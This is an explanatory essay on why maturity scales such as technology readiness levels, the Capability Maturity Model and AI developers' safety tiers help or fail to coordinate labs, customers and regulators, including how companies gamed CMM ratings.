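# Why maturity scales succeed or fail between AI labs and regulators

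## What maturity scales are and how they help two parties coordinate

A maturity scale is a short series of levels that ranks how far a technology, an organisation or a safeguard has developed. The best-known scale, technology readiness levels (TRLs), began at NASA in the 1970s and now has nine levels, from a basic principle on paper to hardware that has flown a successful mission. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates how well an organisation manages its development processes on five levels, and the AI company Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to grade the safeguards around its models.

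Maturity scales tend to appear where one group knows something well and another group has to make a decision about it. For example, engineers know what their prototype can do, and a programme manager must decide whether to build a spacecraft around it. AI developers and regulators are now in much the same position. The developer has tested the model, and the regulator needs some way to tell when the results call for action.

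### Order without distance

Every maturity scale is ordinal, meaning its levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the hardness of minerals as a classic example. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, so scratch tests can rank minerals, but they do not show how much harder one is than the next.

A more everyday example is the scale of language levels, from A1 for beginners to C2, that appears on course brochures and job applications across Europe. It comes from the Council of Europe's *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages*. It ranks people, so it isn't strictly a maturity scale, but it works the same way. The framework warns that the levels are not evenly spaced in the time they take to reach. Many learners need more than twice as long to get from Waystage (A2) to Threshold (B1) as they needed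 to reach Waystage, and the next step, to Vantage (B2), probably takes more than twice as long again. At that rate, a learner who reaches Waystage in one year will reach Threshold after more than three years and Vantage after more than seven, even though a diagram may show the three levels at equal intervals.

This matters as soon as someone does arithmetic with levels. If the language levels are numbered 1 to 6, a class of three pupils all at B1 averages 3, and so does a class with pupils at A1, B1 and C1 (1, 3 and 5). But the numbers only show order, so any other rising series would serve as well. If C1 is numbered 8 and C2 is numbered 9, the mixed class averages 4 while the uniform class stays at 3. The median pupil is at B1 in both classes under both numberings. For this reason, Stevens accepted medians for ordinal scales and warned that means go wrong to the extent that the steps are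 unequal. He did not want to ban means, since they often lead to useful results. Bakke and Haskins (2018), in *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox*, note that TRLs are ordinal too, so the same caution applies to averaging the readiness of a spacecraft's parts.

### The party rated, the rater and the reader

Any level involves three roles: a person or thing receives the level, someone assigns it, and someone reads it and acts on it. British immigration rules keep these roles apart. The applicant takes an English test, a private provider marks it, and the government reads the certificate and decides. The separation is fairly strict. Under the government's guidance, *Prove your knowledge of English for citizenship and settling*, the test must come from an approved provider, and an applicant who takes this route cannot use a school qualification such as a GCSE or an A level instead.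 Some certificates are valid for only two years, which helps protect the government from relying on an outdated level.

Learners can also use the same language levels to rate themselves. In the European Language Portfolio, a personal record of language learning, they go through checklists of "I can" statements to find their own level, as the Council of Europe explains. This takes little effort and is probably accurate enough for planning what to study next, because learners who overrate themselves mislead nobody else. It is less reliable when a learner gives the result to an employer, who cannot tell whether the learner filled in the checklists honestly. The Council of Europe acknowledged while the portfolio was still under consideration that its credibility would depend on people making their entries "responsibly and transparently".

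A purchasing office that rates a supplier's technology and then decides whether to buy it has good reason to rate carefully, because it bears the consequences of its own mistakes. But it can also adjust the level to fit a decision it has already made, and the supplier has no neutral party to appeal to. When a company hires an independent auditor but decides for itself what to do about the findings, the level may be accurate and still change nothing, because acting on it would inconvenience the company.

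People can disagree about a rating without acting in bad faith. Bakke and Haskins describe a 2009 survey in which Robinson and colleagues showed technology developers and managers the same data and got TRL ratings three levels apart, a third of the whole scale. The disagreement came partly from the phrase "relevant environment" in the definitions. Developers tended to think tests in real environments were too expensive, while programme managers thought simulations were too poor a substitute.

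A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its strongest models. The roles are less separate in AI than usual. Where no outsider takes part, the developer owns the model, rates it, and uses the rating to decide which safeguards to apply. Outsiders also read the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists regulators, investors and civil society among those who may expect these frameworks to offer the kind of assurance that risk management frameworks offer in high-risk industries.

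### What two parties gain from a shared level

The most obvious benefit of a maturity scale is a shared vocabulary. A language student who moves from a school in Lyon to one in Leipzig can say she is at level B1, and the new school knows roughly where to place her. The Council of Europe expected common levels to help institutions compare their tests and work together as people moved between education systems. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) found that TRLs appeal for the same reason, since they give engineers from different disciplines a "standard language".

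AI developers do not yet share a maturity scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares an initial set of their frameworks and finds that they cover similar risks with different tiers. One developer, xAI, sets thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. Another sorts its systems into "low risk", "risk identified" and "high risk", and a third uses numbered levels up to 4. A regulator therefore needs to know which developer's framework a label like "level 3" or "high risk" comes from.

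Shared words do not settle when anyone should act. For that, each side has to expect action at the same point and know that the other does too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people manage this. He asked an informal sample, mostly around New Haven, where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City if they could not communicate. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, solutions conspicuous enough that each person can count on the other to think of them.

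Focal points also work between opponents. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each want as much territory as they can get without a clash, and each must draw a line on a map without consulting the other. Twenty-eight players drew the line along the river. The remaining 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a fight. The river may well favour one commander, but the other accepts it because there is no fairer line that both would think of.

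Schelling argued that much the same happens when people can talk. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will assume he will keep retreating. To defend a position, he needs some answer to "If not here, where?", and he has none if the position differs from its neighbours only by degree. Schelling's best-known illustration is poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could recognise the rule "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

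Skill in a language grows gradually, and so, for the most part, does the readiness of a technology or the ability of an AI model. A maturity scale divides that growth into a few named levels, which give two parties definite positions to hold. The Council of Europe admits that any such levels are "to some extent arbitrary". On Schelling's account this is not a serious defect, because people can coordinate on an option that isn't especially correct, such as Grand Central as a place to meet. Ambiguity is a bigger problem. On one of his maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all missed one another. Extra detail also makes coordination harder. When he asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax bill without talking, most split it in proportion to income. When he added details of family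 size and spending habits, most split it equally. If the analogy holds, a level will coordinate two parties only where one scale is the obvious one to use and its definitions are simple enough for both to interpret the same way.

Some AI practice looks weak by that test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a baseline, and that they choose different baselines, sometimes their competitors' models. A baseline of competitors' models moves with every release, so total risk can climb a long way without anyone crossing a line, much as in the case of Schelling's negotiator at 49 per cent.

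Lawmakers can also refer to a level in a rule and leave the description of the skill or technology to somebody else, which may be the most important use of a level for them. The British government's table of 8 January 2026, *English language requirement levels for immigration applications* (2026), lists each visa route with little more than a code, such as A1 for a first family visa or B2 for a student on a bachelor's course, and doesn't describe what a B2 speaker can do. On the same day, the government raised the requirement for skilled workers from B1 to B2 by changing one character and exempting people already admitted under the old rule. NHS Employers passed the change on to the health service in *English language requirements for immigration applications* (2026).

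Because a scale lets a requirement be so short, a small edit can hide a large increase in the work needed to meet it. By the Council of Europe's rule of thumb, many language learners take longer to get from B1 to B2 than they took to reach B1, so raising a requirement from B1 to B2 more than doubles their total study time if they start from nothing.

Lawmakers who wanted a similar shortcut for AI first used a quantity instead of a level. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that regulators have treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capability. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can count operations, so this measure shows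 how far apart two models are in training computation as well as which used more, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Both thresholds are powers of ten, which fits Schelling's finding about how people coordinate. When he asked 41 people to try to name the same sum of money, 38 of them wrote down a power of ten.

### What happens when something hangs on the level

Once a visa, a contract or a legal duty depends on a level, people have a reason to care about the level for its own sake. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good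 measure." Her example was an ordinal scale. The more everyone expects students to earn an upper second-class degree, the less useful that grade is for telling students apart.

A level is informative because it usually accompanies a quality the reader cannot see directly, such as the ability to follow a meeting in English. If the level earns a prize, candidates will look for the easiest way to reach it. Some shortcuts, such as drilling the formats of one particular test, do little for the quality itself. More people then hold the level, but a smaller share of them have the quality, and the reader may go on trusting the level as before. Meeting the wording of a level without the quality it is meant to show is called gaming. It differs from inflation, which means reporting a higher level than the evidence supports, and understatement, which means reporting a lower one.

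How people are likely to distort a rating depends on how the level affects its holder. A level is "rewarded" if the holder gains from being placed higher, and "burdensome" if a higher placing brings duties or limits. (Both terms are coined here.) A B2 certificate is a rewarded level, and so is a TRL where a funding programme uses the scale to decide eligibility, as Olechowski and colleagues report of the European Commission's Horizon 2020. People are tempted to inflate rewarded levels and understate burdensome ones. A level's consequences can also influence raters who have nothing to gain personally. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, has grown more reluctant to declare a species extinct, because the declaration can remove legal protection.

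An AI capability threshold is a described ability of a model that is meant to trigger stronger safeguards, so reaching one places a burden on the developer almost by definition. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* finds thresholds of this kind in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They usually form half of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches the threshold, stated safeguards will be in place. The safeguards are the other half, and a high rating for them benefits the developer, because a developer that can show strong safeguards may release the model. A company that wanted to ship quickly would therefore have reason to understate the model's danger and overstate its safeguards, and any check on such a commitment has to look for both.

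There are four broad views of these scales. The first is that they give people with different interests a common language. The second is that people game levels that are rewarded, and the third is that one number can't convey all the information a decision needs. The fourth is that AI safety duties should be tied to levels despite these problems. The views differ on five questions: whether higher levels go with better results, whether raters push levels up or down, whether outside assessment keeps levels accurate, whether readers understand what a level means, and whether anyone can measure AI capability thresholds and keep them stable.

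## The case for a common language, from technology readiness levels

Technology readiness levels are the best evidence that a maturity scale can serve as a common language. NASA devised them to settle a practical disagreement among its own staff, and over the next forty years defence ministries, other space agencies and the European Union's research programme adopted them.

### What counted as proof

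NASA reviews a vehicle before launch to check that it is fit to fly. In 1969, while planning space stations to follow the Apollo programme, the agency considered a similar review to check whether engineers could develop a proposed vehicle at all (Héder, 2017, *From NASA to EU*). By the 1970s, the Explorer, Pioneer, Mariner and Apollo programmes had left NASA with a large stock of new technology, which the managers of later missions hoped to adapt. Other groups at the agency were also trying out new concepts, but too often the missions did not adopt them.

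Olechowski and colleagues quote NASA staff, who later blamed the "differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about proof of readiness. A researcher might call a sensor ready once it worked on a bench, while a mission planner would want to know whether it could survive a launch and then work in a vacuum. When NASA's managers compared successful handovers with failed ones, they found that in the successful cases the researchers had brought their technology close to flight readiness before passing it on.

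Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Its seven levels had no formal definitions until 1989, when Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen published them in a paper on the agency's technology strategy. NASA had begun to let researchers develop technology before any mission required it. Managers could not judge such technology by its performance on a mission, so they needed another way to assess it.

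The levels replaced four looser labels: "basic research", "feasibility", "development" and "demonstration". People can more easily agree on whether a component has worked in a simulated space environment, which was enough for level 5, than on whether a project has moved from feasibility to development. The level required for flight depended on the part. Héder notes that NASA would accept electronic circuits at level 5 but wanted propulsion systems to reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7.

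### What each level records

*Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) set out the nine-level version that most organisations now follow, with a description, an example and a rough cost for each level. Each level above the second combines what engineers have built with where it has worked, and an outsider can check both. The examples below come from that paper.

| Level | What exists | Where it has worked | Example |
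|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reported scientific principle | Nowhere yet | The strength of a new fibre at different temperatures |
| 2 | An idea for using the principle | Nowhere yet | Telescope sensors based on a new superconductor |
| 3 | Analysis, plus an experiment on the critical function | Laboratory | Hydrogen brought to the temperature and pressure that a new propulsion concept needs |
| 4 | Basic components, roughly connected | Laboratory | Control algorithms running with bench-top gyroscopes and simulated vehicle inputs |
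| 5 | Components with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment | A solar array in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system or subsystem | Relevant environment, on the ground or in space | A small working radiator aboard a Space Shuttle |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale | Space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
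| 8 | The actual system | Qualifying tests, on the ground or in space | A new control algorithm loaded onto the Hubble telescope and tested in orbit |
| 9 | The actual system | A real mission | A new artificial intelligence tool at work in mission control |

From level 4 upwards, the short definitions change either the hardware or the test environment, one at a time. Level 5 moves the components from the laboratory to a relevant environment, level 6 replaces them with a prototype, and level 7 moves the prototype into space. In practice the hardware and the environment tend to change together, since Mankins also expects more realistic hardware at level 5 and a larger prototype at level 7. But separating them makes a rating easier to argue about, because a sceptic can accept that a prototype is good enough and still object to the test.

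The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used an imaginary aircraft radio to explain the scale in 1999. In GAO's *Best Practices*, the radio reaches level 3 when its designers have analytical studies and some tests of separate elements, such as a circuit. The example skips level 4. By Mankins's definition, the radio would reach that level once its basic pieces worked together in a laboratory. At level 5, engineers have connected hand-built versions of all the basic elements and tested them together. The result may work like a radio, but it looks like a set of parts wired together on a sheet of plywood.

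At level 6 the engineers have shown a proper but still generic model working in a laboratory. To reach level 7 they tailor it to a particular aircraft, put the components in a case that resembles the final design, and demonstrate them aboard a stand-in for that aircraft. The radio reaches level 8 when they install the finished version in the real cockpit and test it alongside the other equipment, and level 9 after several successful test missions.

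Even this example leaves room for dispute. A strict reader of Mankins could put the plywood radio at level 4, because GAO mentions no realistic surroundings for the test. The same reader might question level 6, which GAO awards for a demonstration in a laboratory. A laboratory can be a relevant environment if it reproduces the conditions that matter, and for a radio it perhaps can. Mankins thought that only space was a relevant environment for a space radiator that sprays liquid droplets, because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works. Someone therefore has to judge which conditions matter before applying the definition, and developers and managers disagreed on this judgement in the survey that Bakke and Haskins describe.

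### How a level became a gate

A Senate subcommittee had asked GAO whether commercial practices could improve weapons programmes, many of which ran late and over budget. GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies what readiness level each had reached when it entered a product or programme, and it linked low levels to later cost increases and delays. It used the same scale for technologies as different as an Army helicopter rotor and voice-activated controls for Ford cars.

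The scale also made it possible to compare organisations' rules. When the leading commercial firms translated their own methods into TRLs, most required level 8 before they would include a new technology in a product. The Air Force Research Laboratory accepted level 7 at the nearest equivalent stage of a weapons programme. GAO noted an exception for space technology, which developers generally accepted at level 6 because reaching a higher level would have required testing it in space.

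According to Héder, GAO recommended that the Department of Defense acquire nothing below level 7. Olechowski and colleagues write that the department required TRLs in all new procurement programmes from 2001. But the minimum at its main gate, Milestone B, was only level 6, according to Taylor's Pentagon slides, *DoD Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Policy* (2007). Milestone B is the decision that officially starts a major programme and commits large sums to it. Level 7 was the minimum for Milestone C, which comes before production.

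Congress then put the lower gate into law. Under the defence authorisation act for 2006, a major programme could not pass Milestone B until the responsible official certified that its technology had worked "in a relevant environment". The clause that Taylor reproduces uses the scale's wording but gives no level number, and the department read it as level 6. The law allowed waivers on national security grounds, though officials had granted none by September 2007.

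In its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), GAO still prefers that a technology reach level 7 before product development begins, but recommends level 6 as the minimum. The scale has made the disagreement between GAO and the department easy to state, though it hasn't resolved it. The department will start a programme after a convincing test in simulated conditions, while GAO would rather wait until a prototype has worked in real ones.

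A gate also makes it more important to judge environments correctly. Taylor defines a relevant environment as a set of test conditions that give confidence that the technology will do its job across the full range of required uses. He describes a project for an advanced seacraft in which both contractors proposed to use existing hulls, one of them from a commercial ferry that carried passengers at sea every day. That service suggests level 7, but if the military craft may carry different loads at different speeds in rougher water, the service might count only as a relevant environment, which would put the hull at level 6. Taylor advised finding out what drives the hull's performance before choosing.

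### How GAO runs an assessment

GAO's guide, written with advice from more than 180 experts, breaks an assessment into five steps. The programme manager or technology developer first drafts a plan that states the purpose of the assessment, the definitions of the levels, the time and money available, and how the report will treat dissent. A team of independent experts, often from outside the programme office, then reviews the plan and may ask for changes.

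The second step is to choose the critical technologies, because a large system has too many parts to rate them all. A technology is critical if the system cannot meet its requirements without it and if it is new or used in a new way. The assessors work through a breakdown of the whole system and record why they included some technologies and left out others. For each critical technology, they define a relevant environment based on the features of the real operating conditions that put it most at risk. A team that followed this advice would have settled the question about the ferry before anyone proposed a rating.

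The third step is rating. The team and the programme manager first agree on what kinds of evidence would show that a technology has reached its goal. For hardware at level 6, GAO expects laboratory results from a prototype close to the final system in performance, weight and volume. The team should also learn who ran the tests, what problems they met, and how the test conditions differed from real ones. It interviews the testing officials and confirms that the test article was acceptable. If the evidence is insufficient, the team can ask for more or decline to give a rating.

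In the fourth step, the team writes a report, citing its evidence down to the chapter or page. Managers check the facts and add a written response. If they still disagree with the team about a level, the report gives both views and the evidence for each. Finally, decision makers use the report, which should reach them before they decide. When a technology falls short, they can switch to a more mature alternative, discuss changing the requirements with the user, or plan the work needed to bring it up to standard. They should not wait long, because GAO's experts estimate that a rating stays useful for between one and six months.

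Much of this procedure addresses NASA's original problem, because researchers and planners who agree in advance on what will count as proof have less to argue about when the results come in. But the full procedure takes time and money, and some experts worried that managers would stop assessing their technologies if every assessment had to be so thorough. GAO therefore accepts lighter self-assessments for a team's own planning and reserves the full procedure for major funding commitments.

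### What Héder thinks the scale lost

The European Space Agency adopted TRLs in the mid-2000s, and in 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for space systems with three examples for every level. The scale was also moving into civilian research policy. In 2011 an expert group of representatives from large industries advised the EU to apply TRLs across its research funding. Many of these industries already used the scale to qualify as suppliers to space and military agencies. The group hoped to close what it called the "valley of death", the gap between Europe's strong basic research and its weaker record of turning research into products. From 2014 the EU's research programme, Horizon 2020, used the levels to define what it would fund. Nanotechnology projects, for example, were to start at level 4 or 5 and aim for level 6.

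Héder argues that the scale became less concrete at each of these stages. Horizon 2020 defined level 4 in four words, "technology validated in laboratory". NASA and the US Department of Defense had developed their levels together with assessment guidelines, and had people outside the research team apply them. Outside space, weapons and to some extent software, EU applicants had no comparable guidelines, so they had no undisputed way to establish a level. The EU also didn't keep anything like NASA's separate flight thresholds for electronics and propulsion.

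The EU also handled handovers less carefully than NASA. NASA's basic research programmes covered levels 1 to 4 and deliberately overlapped with its more focused ones, which covered levels 3 to 7. Technology generally passed to a flight programme only at level 7. EU calls for proposals set sharp boundaries at various points in the middle of the scale. Héder worried that one organisation would take a technology to level 6 and another would have to finish it without the first one's practical knowledge.

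Funding was also a problem. Mankins had warned that level 4 probably costs several times as much as level 3, and level 5 several times as much again, with the peak usually at level 8. A chief scientist at Boeing found that most projects reached level 6 before the company had committed a tenth of the total funds. Yet one EU scheme expected to take technologies from level 6 to level 9 with grants of one to two million euros, about the same as other parts of the programme offered for moving from level 4 to level 6. Héder estimates that the last three levels actually cost at least ten times as much. The planners seem to have treated equal numerical steps as equal in size, which is an easy mistake to make with an ordinal scale.

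They may also have expected too many projects to finish. At NASA, new projects took up 15 to 20 per cent of the basic research budget each year, and managers made room for them by ending old ones. Héder calculates that if only a tenth of technologies drop out at each step, 43 per cent of those at level 1 will reach level 9. The EU's expert group did not discuss what dropout rate would be normal.

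Héder's most interesting objection is that the environment of software changes all the time, unlike space, where a component that has worked before will probably work again. SHA-1, a method for producing a short digital fingerprint of a file, was secure when it came out in 1995 because forging a fingerprint was practically impossible, even for a rich government. By 2015, rented computers could do it for around $100,000. SHA-1 itself hadn't changed, but after years at level 9 it was no longer fit for use, and the scale has no level for that. Héder concludes that a rating in information technology means little unless it names an environment and a date.

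He predicted that TRLs would cause confusion in Europe and that applicants would abuse them to win funding. He was writing in 2016 and 2017, when hardly any projects under the new rules had ended, and he said it was too early to tell whether the policy had done good or harm.

### What defenders reply

One reply is that people manage worse without a scale. In 2010 GAO found that the US Department of Energy could not tell policymakers how far two key technologies for cutting carbon dioxide emissions from coal plants had progressed. The department did not assess their maturity systematically and had no standard terms for reporting it, as GAO recalls in its guide. Legislators working on climate policy therefore had trouble judging how much more money the technologies would need.

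Defenders can also point to how widely TRLs are used. Héder himself infers from their adoption in defence and space, and from the lack of critical papers, that they work well there. Wide adoption is fairly weak evidence, because many users have no choice. *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) asked 167 people, most of them in aerospace or defence, why their organisations used the scale. The most common answer, given by 75, was that customers required it. Still, 67 said that their industry recommended it as good practice, so customer requirements only partly explain its use.

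The more direct answer to Héder is that each field can write its own guide. GAO encourages organisations to adapt the definitions, and in 2017 the US Department of Transportation published a guidebook for its own research. Héder would welcome this. He thinks a shared vocabulary could be very useful in a continent with so many engineering cultures, and that documented tests at every level would mean closer scrutiny than most fields are used to, provided someone writes the missing guides. He also credits the energy chapter of Horizon 2020 for setting different ranges of levels for different technologies.

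China has tried this remedy. Its military issued two general standards in 2012, followed by seven guides for equipment such as ships, aircraft, aircraft engines and spacecraft. In *A Contrastive Study of Standard Specification for Technology Readiness Assessment*, Cheng, Xing and Song surveyed the institutes that use them. The documents basically met each industry's needs, but nearly 70 per cent of the institutes said that some of the criteria did not match engineering practice, and nearly half wanted more guides. The sample was small, since no answer in the published charts came from more than eight institutes. Poor training may also explain some of the trouble, as only 40 per cent of the institutes regularly organised or attended any. Still, the survey suggests that specialised guides reduce the problem Héder describes without removing it.

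Tailoring also makes the scale less useful as a common language. If shipbuilders and programmers each define level 6 to suit themselves, a minister who reads "level 6" in two funding applications learns less from comparing them. Tomaschek and colleagues observe that organisations have altered the scale only slightly for their industries and have largely kept its format and aim. This keeps the scale recognisable across industries, but leaves guides and assessors to do most of the work of making each level concrete.

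## The case that rewarded levels get gamed, from the Capability Maturity Model

Like technology readiness levels (TRLs), the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) came out of American government work and spread far beyond it. TRLs began as a way for colleagues at one agency to understand each other, but customers soon used the CMM to help decide which companies would get their money. Watts Humphrey, who led the model's development, told the journalist Christopher Koch that when "something simple like a number" has "lots of money" attached to it, "someone's going to cheat". *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for the magazine *CIO*, described how companies cheated.

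### From a questionnaire to a condition for bidding

In the 1980s the US Air Force was paying outside companies to write more and more of its software and had trouble deciding which ones to hire. Carnegie Mellon University won a bid to set up the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a mostly military-funded research centre, to help the Air Force choose better. The SEI hired Humphrey from IBM in 1986. He noticed that all the Air Force's projects were in trouble, whoever was working on them, and concluded that companies needed to change how they worked.

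In *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987) turned this idea into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether every project had a designated software manager. They assumed that the quality of software depends largely on the process that produces it. An assessment team used the answers to place a contractor on one of five levels.

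| Level | Name | How the organisation works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | It has no consistent procedures and may have serious problems with costs and schedules |
| 2 | Repeatable | It uses standard methods to estimate costs, plan schedules and control changes |
| 3 | Defined | It has written down its process, trains people in it, and reviews designs and code |
| 4 | Managed | It measures the process and bases decisions on the data |
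| 5 | Optimizing | It uses the data to find the causes of errors and keep improving the process |

Bill Curtis, a co-author of the later model, explains the order of the levels by comparing it to learning golf. A coach cannot correct a swing that is different every time, so a beginner first has to learn to repeat one, even if it is clumsy. Similarly, Curtis argues in *A Mature View of the CMM* that a software team at level 2 gets its deadlines and its customers' changing demands under control so that it can repeat what worked before. At level 3 the organisation spreads its best methods to all its projects. Level 4 measurements depend on this, because data from projects that all work differently are almost impossible to interpret.

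The scoring in 1987 was fairly crude. To qualify at a level, a contractor had to answer yes to 80 per cent of all the questions up to that level and to 90 per cent of a starred group among them. Humphrey and colleagues admitted that they had chosen these percentages arbitrarily, for the sake of consistency. Because questions from different levels went into one pool, a good score on the easier ones could make up for a poor score on the harder ones. If there were 30 questions for level 2 and 20 for level 3, for example, a contractor that answered yes to all 30 would need only 10 from level 3, provided it also reached 90 per cent on the starred questions.

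The team then averaged the levels of several projects to get a level for the whole organisation. Stevens had cautioned against this kind of arithmetic, which gave a company with projects at levels 1, 1 and 4 the same rating as one with three projects at level 2. Two early critics, Bollinger and McGowan, later called the method's 85 questions "astonishingly sparse" evidence for a label that could bar a company from federal contracts (*A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, 2009).

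In 1991 SEI replaced the questionnaire with a detailed model of good practice and began training and authorising lead appraisers. A lead appraiser heads a team of about three to seven people from the company being assessed. They look for proof that a sample of projects follows the model, and they interview managers and developers in confidence. Paulk, another of the model's co-authors, says work on a second version stopped in 1997 to make way for Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which also covers systems engineering and product development.

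Defence officials had used SEI's evaluations to choose suppliers since 1987. In October 1999 the Pentagon went further and made level 3, or its equivalent, the goal for every contractor writing software for its largest programmes. Contractors below that level had to submit a plan for correcting their weaknesses. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) reprints the memo. (ISACA is the professional association that now owns CMMI.)

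The policy lasted three years. By December 2002 the Pentagon had replaced it with interim guidance that gave no explicit instructions on maturity, and Jarzombek (2002), in *Using CMMI with Defense Acquisition*, told suppliers that the department did not want to require any specific model. But by then the level was valuable even without a Pentagon rule. Koch found that many US agencies insisted on at least level 3, and that companies looking for programmers abroad, especially in India, used level 5 to narrow their lists of candidates. The technology chief of Guardian Life, an American insurer, called level 5 "a condition of getting into the game".

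One organisation had reached level 5 in 1993, and by 2002, 86 said they had, according to Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002). This increase doesn't prove cheating, because the number of organisations in SEI's statistics also grew more than tenfold. The climb from level 1 to level 5 took seven years on average, so many companies that started in the early 1990s could have completed it honestly. But SEI did not guarantee that any of the 86 claims were accurate.

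### How companies got the level without the quality

The first method was to cram. Jesse Martak, who had run a software group at the defence contractor Westinghouse, told Koch that the 1987 questionnaire made it "easy to cram for the test". Koch goes too far in concluding that companies only had to be good at filling out forms. Humphrey and colleagues told assessors to normally allow at least three working days for each contractor and to ask for supporting documents. They also deliberately sent out the questions in advance, hoping that contractors would prepare by improving their work. But a contractor could instead assemble the right documents for the few projects that it and the assessors had agreed to examine.

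Martak considered the 1991 model much harder to fool, at least with a good lead appraiser in charge. Companies responded by preparing their staff. David Constant, a lead appraiser, found that managers at one company had coached all the developers on what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming each interviewee just beforehand, so that nobody had time to rehearse. He thought the company would easily have earned its level anyway, but its managers apparently saw no reason to take the risk. This suggests that coaching is not a reliable sign of a weak company. Employees on the appraisal team were also in an awkward position, because they had to judge their colleagues objectively while their employer hoped for a particular level.

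Some companies tried to buy a level. In about 1994, an appraiser identified by the pseudonym Jane Smith visited a company that wanted to qualify for defence contracts. She could already tell that it was at level 1 when an executive asked her, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith walked out, but a second appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating. Frank Koch, another appraiser, said that Chinese consultancies promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it. Appraisers called this "selling a rating". SEI would acknowledge revoking only one appraiser's licence recently, for wrongly awarding a level 4. Nobody can tell from these stories how common bribery was, because the people involved had reason to hide it and SEI kept its disciplinary records secret.

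A company could also follow the rules and then overstate its result. Appraisers usually examined 10 to 30 per cent of a company's projects, because checking every project at a large firm would have taken too long and cost too much. Yet all the service companies Koch interviewed claimed their level for the whole company. When an SEI official denied that anyone did this, Koch searched a news database and quickly found four companies advertising "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining what the appraisers had examined.

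The companies defended this by arguing that a fair sample should show how the other projects work, because from level 3 upwards an organisation must have a central process that all its projects use. Koch replies that this holds only if everyone actually uses the process. Some Indian firms were hiring 50 or 60 developers a week, and he notes that a company might also have bought others that no appraiser had visited. An editorial by Temin, in *Maintain control*, compares inflated CMM claims to the stereo equipment of the 1960s, when manufacturers could advertise a 25-watt amplifier as having 150 watts of "peak music power". The figure was correct under some rating system, but buyers who didn't know which one would be disappointed.

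Companies could also keep a level indefinitely, because the CMM never required them to repeat an appraisal, even if they had since grown several times larger or lost the people who earned the rating. Most of the experts Koch consulted thought that a rating more than two years old probably no longer described the company. Even honest firms had reasons to avoid a new appraisal, since it alone cost about $100,000 and might lower their level.

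Some companies lied about their level. In 2003 a foreign supplier told a firm in Chicago that it was at level 4 when no appraiser had assessed it. The firm had no independent way to check. SEI received the appraisers' reports but kept them confidential, because it could not be seen to vouch for the results that companies published. "We weren't chartered to be policemen," said Will Hayes, who managed quality for its appraisal programme. A customer could ask the supplier for its appraisal report, but the head of one Indian company at level 5 estimated that fewer than one customer in ten asked for proof.

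Buying a level or making one up is inflation, whereas coaching is closer to gaming.

The top two levels were especially easy to satisfy on paper. *High Maturity Misconceptions* (Hayes, 2007) lists mistaken reasons for thinking that an organisation has reached them. Some companies believed they would get to level 4 by adding control charts, which show when results stray outside their usual range. Another example is a company that runs 42 improvement projects, all on its inspection process, and concludes that it must be at level 5. Hayes treats such cases as honest misunderstandings, and many probably were, but a company that wanted the level for as little work as possible would have done much the same.

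SEI's own experts had worried about this for years. At a 2001 workshop, described in *The 2001 High Maturity Workshop* (Paulk and Chrissis, 2002), a group that included appraisers and SEI staff asked whether a majority of the organisations at levels 4 and 5 were "really just good Level 3 organizations". They could not answer because nobody was checking the accuracy of the ratings, and they acknowledged that the problem might exist only in people's perceptions. The group thought the requirements for the top levels were not clear enough in the model. They wanted detailed public guidance, partly to discourage companies from asking "what is the least I can get away with and still pass".

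### What the Defense Department found

Much of Koch's evidence consists of anecdotes, some of them anonymous. The Department of Defense was in a better position to judge, because it could compare suppliers' ratings with their work on its own contracts. Its officials and industry representatives discussed the problem at a workshop in September 2005, and a government team reviewed their conclusions the following spring. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees suppliers' work for the department, then collected data and confirmed that the ratings suppliers claimed did not match the performance it observed.

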